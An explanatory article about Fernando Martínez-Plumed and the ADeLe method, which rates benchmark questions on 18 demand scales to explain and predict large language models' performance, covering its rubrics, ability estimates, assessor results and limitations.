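# Fernando Martínez-Plumed and the General Scales for AI Evaluation

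## The paper, its authors and the problem it addresses

Fernando Martínez-Plumed is a computer scientist at the Valencian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence at the Universitat Politècnica de València in Spain. He studies how to find out what AI systems can and cannot do, a field called AI evaluation. In March 2025 he and 25 co-authors proposed a new way of testing large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

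Most tests of language models are benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions or problems that researchers call instances. A model answers every instance and receives a score, usually the percentage it got right. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate individual instances by how much they demand of 18 abilities, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences, and then place language models on the same 18 scales. Comparing a model's abilities with an instance's demands should show why the model fails and help predict how it will do on instances it has not yet been given. The collection of 16,108 rated instances is called ADeLe, and the method is now known by the same name.

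### Publication and authorship

The preprint appeared on 9 March 2025, and a revised version followed a week later. *Nature* published the article in April 2026. *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*, a notice on the science-news service AlphaGalileo, gives the reference as volume 652, pages 58 to 67.

Lexin Zhou is the first author, Lorenzo Pacchiardi the second and Martínez-Plumed the third. José Hernández-Orallo, who works at Valencia and Cambridge and has written with Martínez-Plumed for years, is the corresponding author. Zhou lists three affiliations (Cambridge, Microsoft Research Asia and the Valencian institute), which may be why the institutions describe the project differently. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*, the University of Cambridge led the study. Microsoft's *ADeLe* credits the study to Microsoft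 researchers working with Princeton and Valencia.

The preprint does not show what share of the work was Martínez-Plumed's. It identifies the five authors who rated questions by hand, and he is not one of them. The claims about the method therefore belong to the group. His earlier publications are a better guide to his contribution, because several of the paper's main elements appear in work that he co-wrote.

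### Earlier work on abilities and demands

One ingredient is a list of abilities. In *Measuring the occupational impact of AI* (2021), Tolan, Pesole and colleagues studied which occupations AI research was most likely to affect. Martínez-Plumed, then at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, was the third author. Work tasks and AI benchmarks look too different to match directly, so the team linked 59 work tasks to 328 benchmarks through 14 cognitive abilities. Hernández-Orallo and Vold had compiled the list in 2019 by merging categories from human psychology, animal cognition and AI. The main criterion for separating two abilities was whether a system, natural or artificial, could conceivably master one while failing at the other.

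To connect abilities to work tasks, six annotators each entered a 1 wherever they judged an ability absolutely necessary for a task. They discussed the results and then repeated the exercise. An ability counted as required if at least two of the six had chosen it. The resulting table of ones and zeros does not show how much of an ability a task requires. Calculating prices or budgets has a 1 for quantitative and logical reasoning, and so does using advanced mathematics or statistics. The table may be good enough for comparing occupations, but it is not much use for deciding whether a particular model will get a particular problem right, since easy and hard problems differ in how much reasoning they require.

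Zhou and colleagues adapted seven of these abilities to text, split some of them into finer ones, added scales for knowledge and other demands, and replaced the yes-or-no ratings with levels from 0 to 5+. In an intermediate step in 2024, Moros-Daval, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo used a language model to annotate the demands of language tasks. Their version was smaller, had no knowledge scales, and gave examples of each level instead of a detailed rubric.

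### Why an average says little about a single question

Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) described the problem that the method later addressed in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, published in *Science* with Martínez-Plumed as the fifth of 16 authors. They give the example of a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, but misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin and only 0.8% of men with lighter skin. Anyone deciding whether to use the system would need those two error rates, which can't be worked out from the overall accuracy.

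Averaging scores over many tasks creates a further problem. BIG-bench, a benchmark for language models, has more than 200 tasks. A simple average gives a task about understanding sports the same weight as one about causal reasoning, which few people choose to do on purpose. Burnell and colleagues recommended that benchmark designers annotate each instance with the features likely to affect success, and that researchers publish the result for every instance. One analysis they cite found that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues reported their evaluation results in full. They acknowledged that annotation can be laborious and that choosing the features takes time and expertise. Zhou and colleagues reduce the labour by having a language model do the annotation.

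Zhou and colleagues take their own example of an uninformative average from mathematics. DeepSeek-R1, a model released in early 2025 by the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 79.8% on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for school students. From this figure alone, the best estimate of the model's chance of solving any particular problem in the contest is 79.8%, whether the problem is the easiest or the hardest. They add that the figure is also a poor guide to the model's performance on other mathematical benchmarks.

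Two quite different kinds of model can also have the same average score. Of two models that score 80%, one might fail only the hardest fifth of the problems, while the other fails a scattered fifth, including some trivial ones. A user could rely on the first for easy work but would have to check everything the second produced.

### Performance and ability

The paper therefore distinguishes performance from ability. Performance is a score on a given set of instances, so it depends on both the model and the choice of instances. Ability is supposed to be a property of the model alone. Burnell and colleagues had already made this point with their face classifier, whose accuracy rises sharply when it is tested only on light-skinned faces, although its capacity to classify faces has not changed.

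Zhou and colleagues illustrate the difference between accuracy and ability with Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta. The model got 62% right on the roughly 3,800 instances in which no demand exceeds the demand for knowledge of the natural sciences. Its estimated ability on that scale was 4.3, which roughly means that it succeeds half the time when an instance demands level 4.3 and no other demand is higher. Repeating the 699 level-5 instances 500 times would make the test harder and bring accuracy below 40%, but the estimated ability would still be 4.3.

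This works because copying instances changes how many there are at each level but not how often the model succeeds there. Swapping in different level 5 instances would be a more demanding check, because the estimate would hold steady only if the new instances were about as hard for the model as the old ones. The claim that ability does not depend on the choice of questions therefore depends on how well the ratings capture difficulty.

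### Two older remedies

Researchers had already tried to get beyond averages. One approach borrows from psychometrics, the science of measuring human abilities and traits. It uses factor analysis, a standard psychometric technique, to look for a few hidden quantities that would explain the correlations among many models' scores on many benchmarks. If models that do well on one reading test also tend to do well on the others, the analysis may attribute all those scores to a single factor. Someone then has to inspect the factor and decide what to call it.

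Zhou and colleagues object that the answer depends on which models are in the pool, and they contrast two studies. In a separate 2023 paper, Burnell and three co-authors found three factors in language models, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, whereas Ilić and Gignac found a single general factor in 2024. The contrast is suggestive but not a controlled comparison, since the number of factors can also depend on the benchmarks and the analyst's choices.

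Item response theory, another technique from psychometrics, comes closer to what the paper does. It gives each model an ability θ and each instance a difficulty b, and in a common version it sets the chance of a correct answer at

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where a controls how sharply the chance changes as ability passes difficulty. When θ equals b the chance is one half. Some versions fix a at 1, and others add a minimum chance of success to allow for guessing. Martínez-Plumed knows the technique well: he was first author of a 2019 article that applied it to machine-learning classifiers.

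Item response theory estimates θ and b from the same table of results, covering many models and instances, so a model's θ depends on which other models are included. Analysts commonly set the zero of the scale at the pool's average ability. If they add twenty stronger models and rerun the estimation, an older model's θ can drop even though its answers have not changed. Testing agencies can correct for a simple shift like this by reusing some questions across tests. That correction fails if different questions are hard for the new models, which seems more likely with AI systems than with successive years of schoolchildren. Zhou and colleagues call such scores "populational" and present their own as independent of other models. They keep the S-shaped curve but replace the estimated difficulty with a rated demand level, so they can score a model from its own results alone.

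A second problem matters more for prediction. Ordinary item response theory cannot estimate an instance's difficulty, b, until a number of models have answered it, so it cannot predict results on a new instance. An older variant, the linear logistic test model, does better by calculating difficulty from the demands of each item, and in this respect it is the closest predecessor of the new method. But it allows each model only one ability, and its parameters still depend on the population.

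The other remedy is to train a second model to predict whether the first will succeed. In *Training on the Test Set*, Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022) named this second model an assessor and proposed that every deployed AI system should come with its own. An assessor estimates the probability of a result r given a profile π of the AI system and a description μ of the problem. It is trained on the system's test results, which evaluators would otherwise average and put aside.

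The idea has practical appeal because an assessor can give its estimate before the system runs. In another 2022 study that Martínez-Plumed co-wrote, a small language model served as the assessor for a much larger one and rejected nearly half of the cases where the larger model would have failed. Rejecting such cases in advance saves computation and could prevent harm in some settings.

Zhou and colleagues criticise the information that assessors usually work from. A typical assessor receives the text of a question, or a long list of numbers derived from the text, and learns patterns from it. People can rarely interpret these patterns, which also tend to fail on unfamiliar material. For example, if most of the chemistry questions in the training data are hard, an assessor may associate chemical vocabulary with failure and then wrongly predict failure on an easy chemistry quiz. Zhou and colleagues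 still use an assessor, but give it demand ratings instead of text.

Some researchers had already used features that people could understand. Experts built a model of the abilities a task requires and labeled the test items by hand. This gave interpretable profiles but required new expert work for each application. So most methods available in 2025 either needed a lot of expert work or made predictions that nobody could explain.

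### Explanation and prediction

The paper makes two claims. The first is that demand ratings and ability estimates explain what a benchmark really measures and why a model fails a given instance. The second is that the same demand ratings predict success on new instances, including those from tasks and benchmarks not used to train the assessor.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate both with a toy case that has four abilities instead of 18. A model has abilities (1, 2, 4, 2), and an instance has demands (0, 4, 1, 0). The model meets the demands on the first, third and fourth scales, but on the second it has 2 and the instance requires 4. The prediction is therefore that the model will fail, and the explanation is that its second ability is too low.

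The example predicts failure because it compares the scales one at a time. Averages would suggest success, since the model's mean ability is 2.25 and the mean demand is 1.25. The prediction assumes that the model's surplus on the third scale cannot make up for its shortfall on the second, just as skill at arithmetic would not help someone who cannot read the question. It is also probabilistic, because a model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. The same comparison can be used to answer "what if" questions. The model should probably succeed if its ability on the second scale were 5, or if a version of the problem demanded only 1 on that scale.

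## Rating tasks and measuring what a model can do

The first step is to rate the questions, because a model's abilities are estimated from its results on rated questions. Zhou and colleagues wrote a rubric for each of their 18 scales. Each rubric describes one kind of demand, defines the levels from 0 to 5+ and gives three example tasks for each level. They call the set of rubrics DeLeAn, short for "demand-level annotation".

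### The 18 scales

Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities and five cover knowledge. The other two, atypicality and volume, cover things that make a question harder without calling for more thought or knowledge. An atypical question is unlikely to appear in a model's training data, so the model can't simply repeat a memorised answer. Volume reflects, on a logarithmic scale, how long a competent person would need to answer. Ten easy additions, marked correct only if all ten are right, take no more arithmetical skill than one, but they give more chances to make a mistake.

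The table shows the levels that GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that did the rating, gave to a medical question about a 58-year-old man.

| Group | Scale | What the task requires | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Attention and scan | Finding specific elements in the material | 2 |
| | Verbal comprehension | Understanding text | 3 |
| | Verbal expression | Putting ideas into words | 1 |
| | Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | Forming new concepts, drawing analogies | 0 |
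| | Identifying relevant information | Telling what helps from what doesn't | 2 |
| | Critical thinking processes | Monitoring one's own reasoning | 2 |
| | Calibrating knowns and unknowns | Knowing what one doesn't know | 1 |
| | Mind modelling and social cognition | Working out what others believe and want | 0 |
| | Logical reasoning | Applying rules to premises | 3 |
| | Quantitative reasoning | Working with numbers | 2 |
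| | Spatio-physical reasoning | Predicting how objects relate and move | 0 |
| Knowledge | Applied sciences | Medicine, law, engineering and so on | 5 |
| | Customary everyday knowledge | What most adults in a society pick up | 0 |
| | Formal sciences | Mathematics, logic, computer science | 2 |
| | Natural sciences | Physics, chemistry, biology | 4 |
| | Social sciences and humanities | History, psychology, literature | 0 |
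| Extraneous | Atypicality | Coping with an unfamiliar question | 3 |
| | Volume | Getting through a long task | 2 |

Each question also gets a separate unguessability rating from 0 to 100. The team calculates it from the number of answer choices, without a rubric, according to the project's website, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*. A question with four options gets 75 because a random guess has a 75% chance of being wrong. Models don't receive an ability score for unguessability.

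### What a level means

The knowledge rubrics follow the school system. Level 1 is elementary school, level 2 middle school, level 3 high school, level 4 an undergraduate degree and level 5 graduate study or beyond. The other rubrics rely more on examples. For spatio-physical reasoning, copying text from one document to another is level 0, predicting where a thrown ball will land in a mild wind is level 3, and writing assembly instructions for a complex mechanical device is level 5.

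A 3 on one scale should also be comparable with a 3 on another, so Zhou and colleagues tie the levels to how rare success would be among people. A question is at level *l* if a random sample of 10^*l* people has at least a 95% chance of including someone who answers it correctly. If each person succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* people succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 0.95 with *n* = 10^*l* gives

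p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10^l)

This works out at 95% of people for level 0, 26% for level 1, 3% for level 2, 0.3% for level 3, 0.03% for level 4 and 0.003% for level 5. The preprint assigns each question the highest level that passes the test, but "highest" must be a mistake for "lowest", since a question that passes with ten people also passes with a thousand. With that correction, level 3 contains the questions that between 0.3% and 3% of people can answer.

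That is surprisingly few for high-school knowledge, given that most adults in rich countries have finished high school. Zhou and colleagues looked at OECD education figures and estimated that, because people specialise as they advance, roughly one person in 10^(*l* − 1) would answer a level *l* question correctly. This looser rule gives one in 100 for high school and one in 10,000 for graduate study, which fits the bands above. The two rules differ only at level 1, where the looser one implies that everyone would answer correctly.

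People may do better than the demand levels imply. One question in the battery describes a picture 4 cm wide and 6 cm long and asks how long it will be after a proportional enlargement to a width of 10 cm. The human raters and GPT-4o both put its highest demand at level 2, which means at most about a quarter of people should be able to solve it. That seems low for such a simple problem, particularly as it has ten answer choices, so a tenth of people would get it right by guessing.

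Martínez-Plumed and his colleagues also want the levels to form a ratio scale, on which level 6 is twice as demanding as level 3. They explain this by saying that the log odds of success halve when the level doubles. In the logistic curves they fit, however, the log odds fall by a fixed amount per level, so doubling the level halves them only when the model's ability is three times the original level. The ability estimates need evenly spaced levels but don't depend on this claim about doubling. Since the spacing comes from education statistics and judgement, it is safest to treat the levels as ordered, with only approximate distances between them.

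### Checking the annotator

GPT-4o rated one question against one rubric at a time, reasoning step by step before giving a whole number from 0 to 5. Across 16,108 questions and 18 scales, this produced 289,944 ratings. To check them, Zhou and colleagues drew 50 questions for each scale, or 900 in all, and had three of the five authors who served as raters score each one. The raters first worked alone, then met to discuss every case in which their ratings differed by two or more levels, and settled the rest by majority vote.

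They measured agreement with an index called r_WG. It compares the spread of the raters' scores with the spread that random scoring would produce, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Researchers usually regard 0.7 as good. The five people averaged 0.83 before their discussion, with a low of 0.70 for the social sciences. GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus averaged 0.86, with a low of 0.75 for the applied sciences.

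At one point the preprint calls the second set of figures Spearman correlations, but its methods section and the *Nature* supplement both label them r_WG. Unlike a correlation, r_WG measures how close the ratings from people and GPT-4o were, not whether they ranked the questions in the same order. On a six-level scale, two raters can reach 0.86 while typically differing by nearly one level.

The result doesn't depend on GPT-4o. In the supplement, Zhou and colleagues report 0.83 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.74 for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, although its 18 listed figures average 0.77. GPT-4o's ratings were also fairly consistent. When the team reshuffled the answer choices in 200 questions and had GPT-4o rate them again, agreement with the original ratings was 0.92.

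Some individual ratings were still far apart. For a biology question about the results of fertilisation, the human raters saw no demand for applied science, while GPT-4o rated that demand at 4. The supplement lists several gaps of two or more levels on a question's highest-rated scale, and GPT-4o gave the higher rating in all of them. This may be partly a selection effect, since a scale on which GPT-4o overrates a question is more likely to be the question's highest-rated scale.

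The checks provide good evidence that a language model can apply the rubrics much as their authors do. Outsiders might agree less, because they wouldn't share the authors' understanding of what each level should mean. Zhou and colleagues accept that no ground truth exists for the levels and look to predictive success for further support.

### What benchmarks really demand

The battery, ADeLe, draws on 63 tasks from 20 benchmarks, most of them from papers at the main AI conferences of 2024. Zhou and colleagues kept only benchmarks on which models comparable to GPT-4 scored below 75%, and took at most 500 questions from each task. They then cut the set from 21,996 questions to 16,108. They removed questions that GPT-4o flagged as subjective, ambiguous or wrongly answered in the source. A researcher who reviewed 50 of those flagged for wrong answers agreed with 32% of the flags and was unsure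 about 62%, so the team probably removed some sound questions too. They also dropped about 12% of the remaining questions because two grading models disagreed on whether GPT-4o had answered them correctly.

Because every question was rated on the same scales, the team could compare what a benchmark's designers claimed to measure with what its questions required. A good test of logical reasoning has questions at many levels of logical reasoning, which the team calls sensitivity, and requires little of any other ability, which it calls specificity. Many benchmarks lack one or the other. The Civil Service Examination questions, supposedly a test of logic, make considerable demands on nearly every scale except spatial reasoning and verbal expression. TimeQA and two similar tests of reasoning about time cover only a narrow range of difficulty. Across the battery, most questions require no social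 cognition or spatial reasoning.

In a later post urging researchers to adopt the method, the ADeLe team turned this comparison into a validity score for 14 benchmarks. The post gives no formula, but the scores fit dividing the number of scales that a benchmark both claims to measure and does measure by the total number that it claims to measure or does measure. SciBench, a set of university science problems, scored highest at 40%, with two out of five scales overlapping. Nine benchmarks scored 0%, including the questions from the SAT and from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

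The LSAT's score of 0% means that none of the scales its designers named met the team's threshold for "measured". The questions may still require reasoning. The post doesn't state the threshold, and a more lenient one could raise many of the scores. The demand profiles are more informative because they show how many questions sit at each level, so readers can decide what is enough.

### From results to abilities

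Once the questions have ratings, a new model only has to answer them. It is harder to work out which ability a wrong answer reflects. A model that fails the medical question in the table might lack medical knowledge, or it might have misread the text. Ideally, each scale would have questions that tested only that ability, but Zhou and colleagues found very few of these. Testing every combination of levels is also impractical, since 18 scales with six levels each have about 100 trillion combinations.

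They settled on a compromise called dominant slices. To measure a model at level *l* of a scale, they use the questions rated *l* on that scale and no higher than *l* on any other. The medical question therefore counts only towards the applied sciences, at level 5. If two scales tie for the highest level, the question counts towards both. They argue that this removes questions in which some other demand matters more, while still using most of the battery on one scale or another. They also don't have to assume how far one ability can make up for another.

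They then calculate the share of correct answers at each level and fit the S-shaped curve of item response theory, with the rated level *l* in place of the difficulty *b*. The fit yields values for a and θ. All levels have equal weight, except that those with fewer than 100 questions count for less. The authors also add an invented data point, called an anchor, which assumes that every model scores zero at level 20. The anchor carries half of the total weight, but it hardly affects the fit for a model whose success drops off within the tested range, because that model's curve is already close to zero long before level 20.

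Llama-3.1-405B's score of 4.3 for the natural sciences is one such case. The score is based on 57 questions at level 2, 663 at level 3, 2,366 at level 4 and 699 at level 5, with none at level 1. The model answered fewer than 40% of the level 5 questions correctly, so its curve crosses 50% within the range the questions cover.

Formally, the ability is the area under the curve from level 0 upwards, which equals ln(1 + e^(aθ))/a. If the curve starts near 100%, this is almost the same as θ, the level at which the model succeeds half the time. For weak models, the two can differ noticeably. With a = 1, a model that succeeds only half the time at level 0 has θ = 0 but an ability of 0.69. The area has the advantage of never being negative.

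### The profiles of 15 models

Zhou and colleagues measured six models from OpenAI, five from Meta's Llama family and four from DeepSeek, none released after January 2025. The DeepSeek models are distilled, meaning they are small models trained to imitate the outputs of a larger one, DeepSeek-R1.

Scores on the knowledge scales mostly rose with model size. The largest models scored highest, and the small and distilled ones did much worse. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a long chain of thought before answering, did better on the scales for logical and quantitative reasoning and for identifying relevant information. Even a distilled model with 7 billion parameters improved on these.

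More surprisingly, reasoning models also did better on social cognition. The authors urge caution, because only about 300 questions bear on this scale, 13 of them at level 5. The questions may explain part of the result. Both the human raters and GPT-4o gave a 5 for social cognition to a question about a celebrity deciding whether to answer gossip in the press. The task is to pick the statement that must be true if the passage is true, which is a logic problem about people. A model that had improved only at logic would probably do better on it.

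Part of the reasoning models' advantage may come from a higher output limit. They could write up to 16,384 tokens (word fragments) per answer, while the other models had to stop at 2,000.

Abilities rose with size in both the Llama and DeepSeek families, but in the supplement Zhou and colleagues note that the gain from the second-largest to the largest model was small on nearly every scale. They take this as a sign of diminishing returns. The evidence is weak because each family has only one such step. The last Llama step multiplied the parameter count by 4.5, compared with about eight for the step before, so a smaller gain is unsurprising. The two largest Llama models also come from different releases.

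### From "can it reason?" to "how much?"

The supplement also applies the scales to the public debate over whether language models can reason. In the years up to 2025, researchers cited high scores on some benchmarks as proof that they can, and low scores on others as proof that they can't. Zhou and colleagues rated the questions in 12 of these benchmarks and found that the two sides had been testing different things.

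GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems on which many models score close to 100%, places only low demands on reasoning. GPQA, a set of expert science questions that people often cite as evidence of reasoning, depends mainly on knowledge, and its reasoning demands are around level 3. In OlymMATH, a collection of olympiad problems, reasoning demands are mostly around level 3 in the easy half and level 4 in the hard half. A distilled DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters scored 61.8% on the easy half and 13.3% on the hard half, so it could seem good or bad at reasoning depending on which score a reader saw.

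The authors therefore propose asking up to what level a model can reason, and under what other demands. The ADeLe team answers that "AI can reason, but only up to a point", and that point differs between models. This question is better than the old one, and the answer explains the OlymMATH result well. However, the team measured models from 2025 or earlier, so the levels it found don't show where the limit is now.

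The proposal settles less when people disagree about what counts as reasoning. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a much-discussed 2025 paper, Shojaee and colleagues gave models puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi and found that success collapsed as the number of discs grew. Zhou and colleagues reply that extra discs mainly increase volume, while the reasoning demands stay at middling levels. That is true by their rubrics, but someone who thinks keeping track of a long plan is part of reasoning could accept all their ratings and still call the collapse a failure to reason.

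### Where the estimates can fail

The most obvious problem is the scarcity of hard questions. Only one question counts at level 5 for verbal expression, 13 for social cognition and 19 for attention. No question in the battery is rated above 5, because the top category includes everything from 5 upwards. Strong models still succeed on many level 5 questions, so their curves cross the 50% mark somewhere beyond the data, at a point that depends heavily on the anchor at level 20. By a rough calculation, a model that got 90% right at every level from 2 to 5 would receive an ability of 8 or more.

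Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the shortage and propose a second rubric that would spread the questions now in the top category over levels 5 to 10+. Until that rubric exists, any much harder questions added to the battery would go into the same category as the current top-level ones. Models would then succeed less often at "level 5", which would lower their ability scores, even though those scores are supposed not to depend on the choice of questions.

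Outside analysts who reused the published scores raise further objections to the selection rule. Suppose a model knows a lot of medicine but has an ability of only 2 in the natural sciences. It would probably fail the medical question in the table, which demands level 4 in that field, and the rule would count the failure against its applied science. A model can also use a strength to make up for a weakness. According to the rubrics, a question about the weekday of a famous event requires calculation, but a model that remembers the answer can give it without calculating.

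The rule also treats questions alike if they share the same highest level. A question that demands level 5 in logic and little else counts as much towards logical ability as one that demands level 5 in logic and nine other scales, although the second is surely harder. If a battery contains many questions of the second kind, a model will look worse at logic than it is.

Zhou and colleagues concede much of this in the supplement. Their estimates depend on how the demands correlate in the battery, and the researchers expect poorer calibration when the questions are less pure. A model's score doesn't change when other models join the comparison, but it could change with a different mix of questions. They found nearly the same profiles after removing many questions with similar ratings, which left 6,179. Because all of those questions come from the original 20 benchmarks, the test shows that the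 full battery is quite repetitive, but not that a new set of questions would give the same abilities.

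## Predicting success on unfamiliar tasks

The demand levels have no ground truth, so the best way to test them is to see whether they predict which questions a model will get right. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate assessor for each of the 15 models. Each assessor takes a question's 18 demand levels and unguessability rating and estimates the probability that the model will answer correctly.

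### The assessors and how to score them

The assessor is a random forest, a standard machine-learning method that averages the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree puts a question through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether its logical reasoning level is 4 or higher, to match it with a group of training questions that have similar ratings. The tree's prediction is the model's success rate in that group. Because the tests come in sequence, a forest can capture combinations of demands, such as when heavy calculation causes failures mainly in long problems.

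Two alternative assessors predict success from the text of a question. One is another random forest, which uses word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. It averages the embeddings of all the words in the question, so it loses their order. The other is Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model that the team fine-tuned to make these predictions.

Training took 4 seconds per model for the ratings, 160 seconds for the embeddings and about 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned Llama. The 4 seconds don't include rating the questions. A language model must apply all 18 rubrics to each new question before a prediction is possible.

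The team used two measures. One of them, AUROC, is the chance that the assessor gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Suppose the assessor gives questions A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, and the model then answers only A and B correctly. Three of the four pairs of a success and a failure are in the right order, but B has a lower probability than C, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

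Calibration error measures how far an assessor's predicted probabilities are from the model's actual success rates. If an assessor gives 100 questions a probability of 0.8 and the model gets 70 of them right, the gap is 0.1. If it gives another 300 questions a probability of 0.3 and the model gets 90 right, there is no gap. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of questions, which is 0.025 here. An assessor needs to do well on both measures, because one that always returned the model's average accuracy would be perfectly calibrated on familiar material but would not separate the questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong.

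### Three tests of increasing difficulty

The easiest test used new instances of familiar tasks. The team divided the battery into ten parts, trained on nine and predicted the tenth, then repeated this for each part. An assessor tested on a physics question from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with 14 subject areas, had already trained on other physics questions from the same benchmark. In the next test, the team held out whole tasks, such as all the MMLU-Pro physics questions. In the hardest test, it held out whole benchmarks, so an assessor tested on MMLU-Pro had trained on none of its questions.

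The averages below give more weight to models with higher accuracy.

| Test | Measure | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New instances | AUROC | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| | Calibration error | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Held-out tasks | AUROC | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| | Calibration error | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Held-out benchmarks | AUROC | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
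| | Calibration error | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings rank questions no better than the fine-tuned Llama does, though they are better calibrated. The ratings outperform Llama on unfamiliar material, which fits Zhou and colleagues' criticism of text-based assessors.

The embeddings' performance collapsed, but they were a weak baseline because the team used GloVe, a method from 2014. *No Answer Needed* (2025), a study of predicting accuracy from the question alone, used a newer OpenAI embedding model for its text-based assessors, which represents each question with 3,072 numbers. The fine-tuned Llama is a stronger baseline, and the ratings beat it by about 0.06 on held-out benchmarks.

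Strangely, the embeddings also fall below 0.5 (0.40 for GPT-4o), which means they rank questions slightly worse than chance. One possible reason is that removing a hard benchmark raises the average success rate in the remaining training data. An assessor that has learned little beyond that average will then overestimate success on the questions the model tends to fail.

Even in the hardest test, a held-out benchmark could resemble those used in training. The 20 benchmarks come from nine sources, and six of the benchmarks belong to TimeBench, a collection of tests about time. When the team held out TimeQA, the assessor could still train on other TimeBench questions about the order of events. This overlap could help the text-based assessors as much as the one that uses ratings, so it doesn't necessarily exaggerate that assessor's lead, but all three might do worse on unfamiliar material.

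The tables also give only one figure per model for each test. An assessor can get a good AUROC by predicting more failures on olympiad problems than on date arithmetic, even if it is not very good at telling a hard olympiad problem from an easier one. The paper's opening criticism of average scores was about distinguishing between problems of the same kind, and the published figures don't show how well the ratings do that.

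### The drop for reasoning models

The predictions worsen most for reasoning models when the benchmark is new. Between the easiest and hardest tests, the AUROC for predicting the success of OpenAI's o1 falls from 0.85 to 0.71, while for GPT-4o it falls from 0.88 to 0.83. On held-out benchmarks, the fine-tuned Llama predicts o1's success with an AUROC of 0.70, almost matching the ratings, but the ratings give much better calibrated predictions, with an error of 0.015 against 0.095.

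Zhou and colleagues give two reasons for the weaker results. First, the 20 benchmarks leave many combinations of demands unrepresented, and some benchmarks, such as the chemistry collection ChemLLMBench, have demand profiles that hardly overlap with the rest. An assessor has to extrapolate to combinations it has never trained on. Second, too few questions are hard enough to make the best models fail regularly.

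Sparse coverage is a more convincing explanation for the drop than the shortage of hard questions, which affects all three tests equally. The team predicts that a battery covering the whole range of demands would bring results on new benchmarks up to the level of familiar ones, but it has not tested this. Questions with identical ratings may also differ in ways the scales miss, such as an unusual answer format, in which case adding benchmarks would help less than the team hopes.

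### How much the 18 scales add

A simpler method might do almost as well. For the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5, with no rubric, and trained a random forest on that single number. They also tried subsets of the 19 ratings. The table shows the average AUROC for each. (The supplement seems to have swapped two captions for the single-score results, so the figures here follow the values it quotes for comparison.)

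| Input to the random forest | New instances | Held-out tasks | Held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| All except atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| The six most useful ratings | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| One difficulty score | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The full set of 19 ratings predicts success better than the single difficulty score, by 0.11 on familiar tasks but only about 0.05 on new benchmarks. The single score does almost as well on less familiar material, presumably because such a simple relationship leaves little room for learning the quirks of particular benchmarks. For the two largest distilled DeepSeek models, it outperforms the full set on held-out benchmarks by about 0.01.

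Part of the remaining lead may come from knowing the number of answer choices, since unguessability is one of the two most useful ratings. A user could also combine unguessability with a single difficulty score, but the team doesn't report that combination. It did combine the score with two existing classifications of tasks, and the better of these reached 0.71 on held-out benchmarks.

The six most useful ratings are calibrating knowns and unknowns, unguessability, knowledge of the formal sciences, conceptualisation, logical reasoning and identifying relevant information. They predict success on new benchmarks nearly as well as the full set does. This comparison slightly overstates their performance, because the team chose the six using assessors trained on the whole battery, including the benchmarks it later held out. Zhou and colleagues argue for keeping all the scales because the best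 subset depends on the models and benchmarks. For the DeepSeek models, for example, spatio-physical reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences are among the top five.

Atypicality, volume and unguessability reach 0.74 in predicting success on familiar tasks. This means much of a model's success depends on how familiar, long and guessable a question is, rather than on the ability the benchmark is supposed to test.

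The results don't depend much on which model does the rating. With DeepSeek-V3 as the annotator, the averages are 0.84, 0.81 and 0.74. With Llama-3.1-8B, which is far cheaper to run, they are 0.80, 0.76 and 0.71. GPT-4o remains the most predictable of the 15 models in both cases, so its high score is not simply a result of rating the questions itself. But its results may be less noisy than the other models' because the team had removed questions on which the two graders disagreed about GPT-4o's answer.

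### Predicting with abilities instead

The random forest learns directly from the demand ratings and the model's past results, without using the 18 ability scores. Its strong predictions therefore support the demand ratings but provide little evidence about whether the ability scores are right. Microsoft describes the predictions differently, as the result of comparing a model's ability profile with the demands of a task.

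The supplement does include a formula that uses the abilities. For each scale, it subtracts the demand *d* from the ability *a* and converts the difference into a probability with the S-shaped curve of item response theory, with the slope fixed at 1:

σ(a − d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − d)))

A nineteenth term, *g*, is the chance of guessing correctly, which is (100 − unguessability)/100. The formula then combines all 19 into a generalised mean:

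S = [(σ(a₁ − d₁)^r + … + σ(a₁₈ − d₁₈)^r + g^r) / 19]^(1/r)

The number *r* controls how much strengths can make up for weaknesses. At *r* = 1 the formula is the ordinary average, and as *r* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which low values pull down more strongly. If *r* is very negative, the result is close to the lowest of the 19 values, so one serious shortfall is enough to predict failure.

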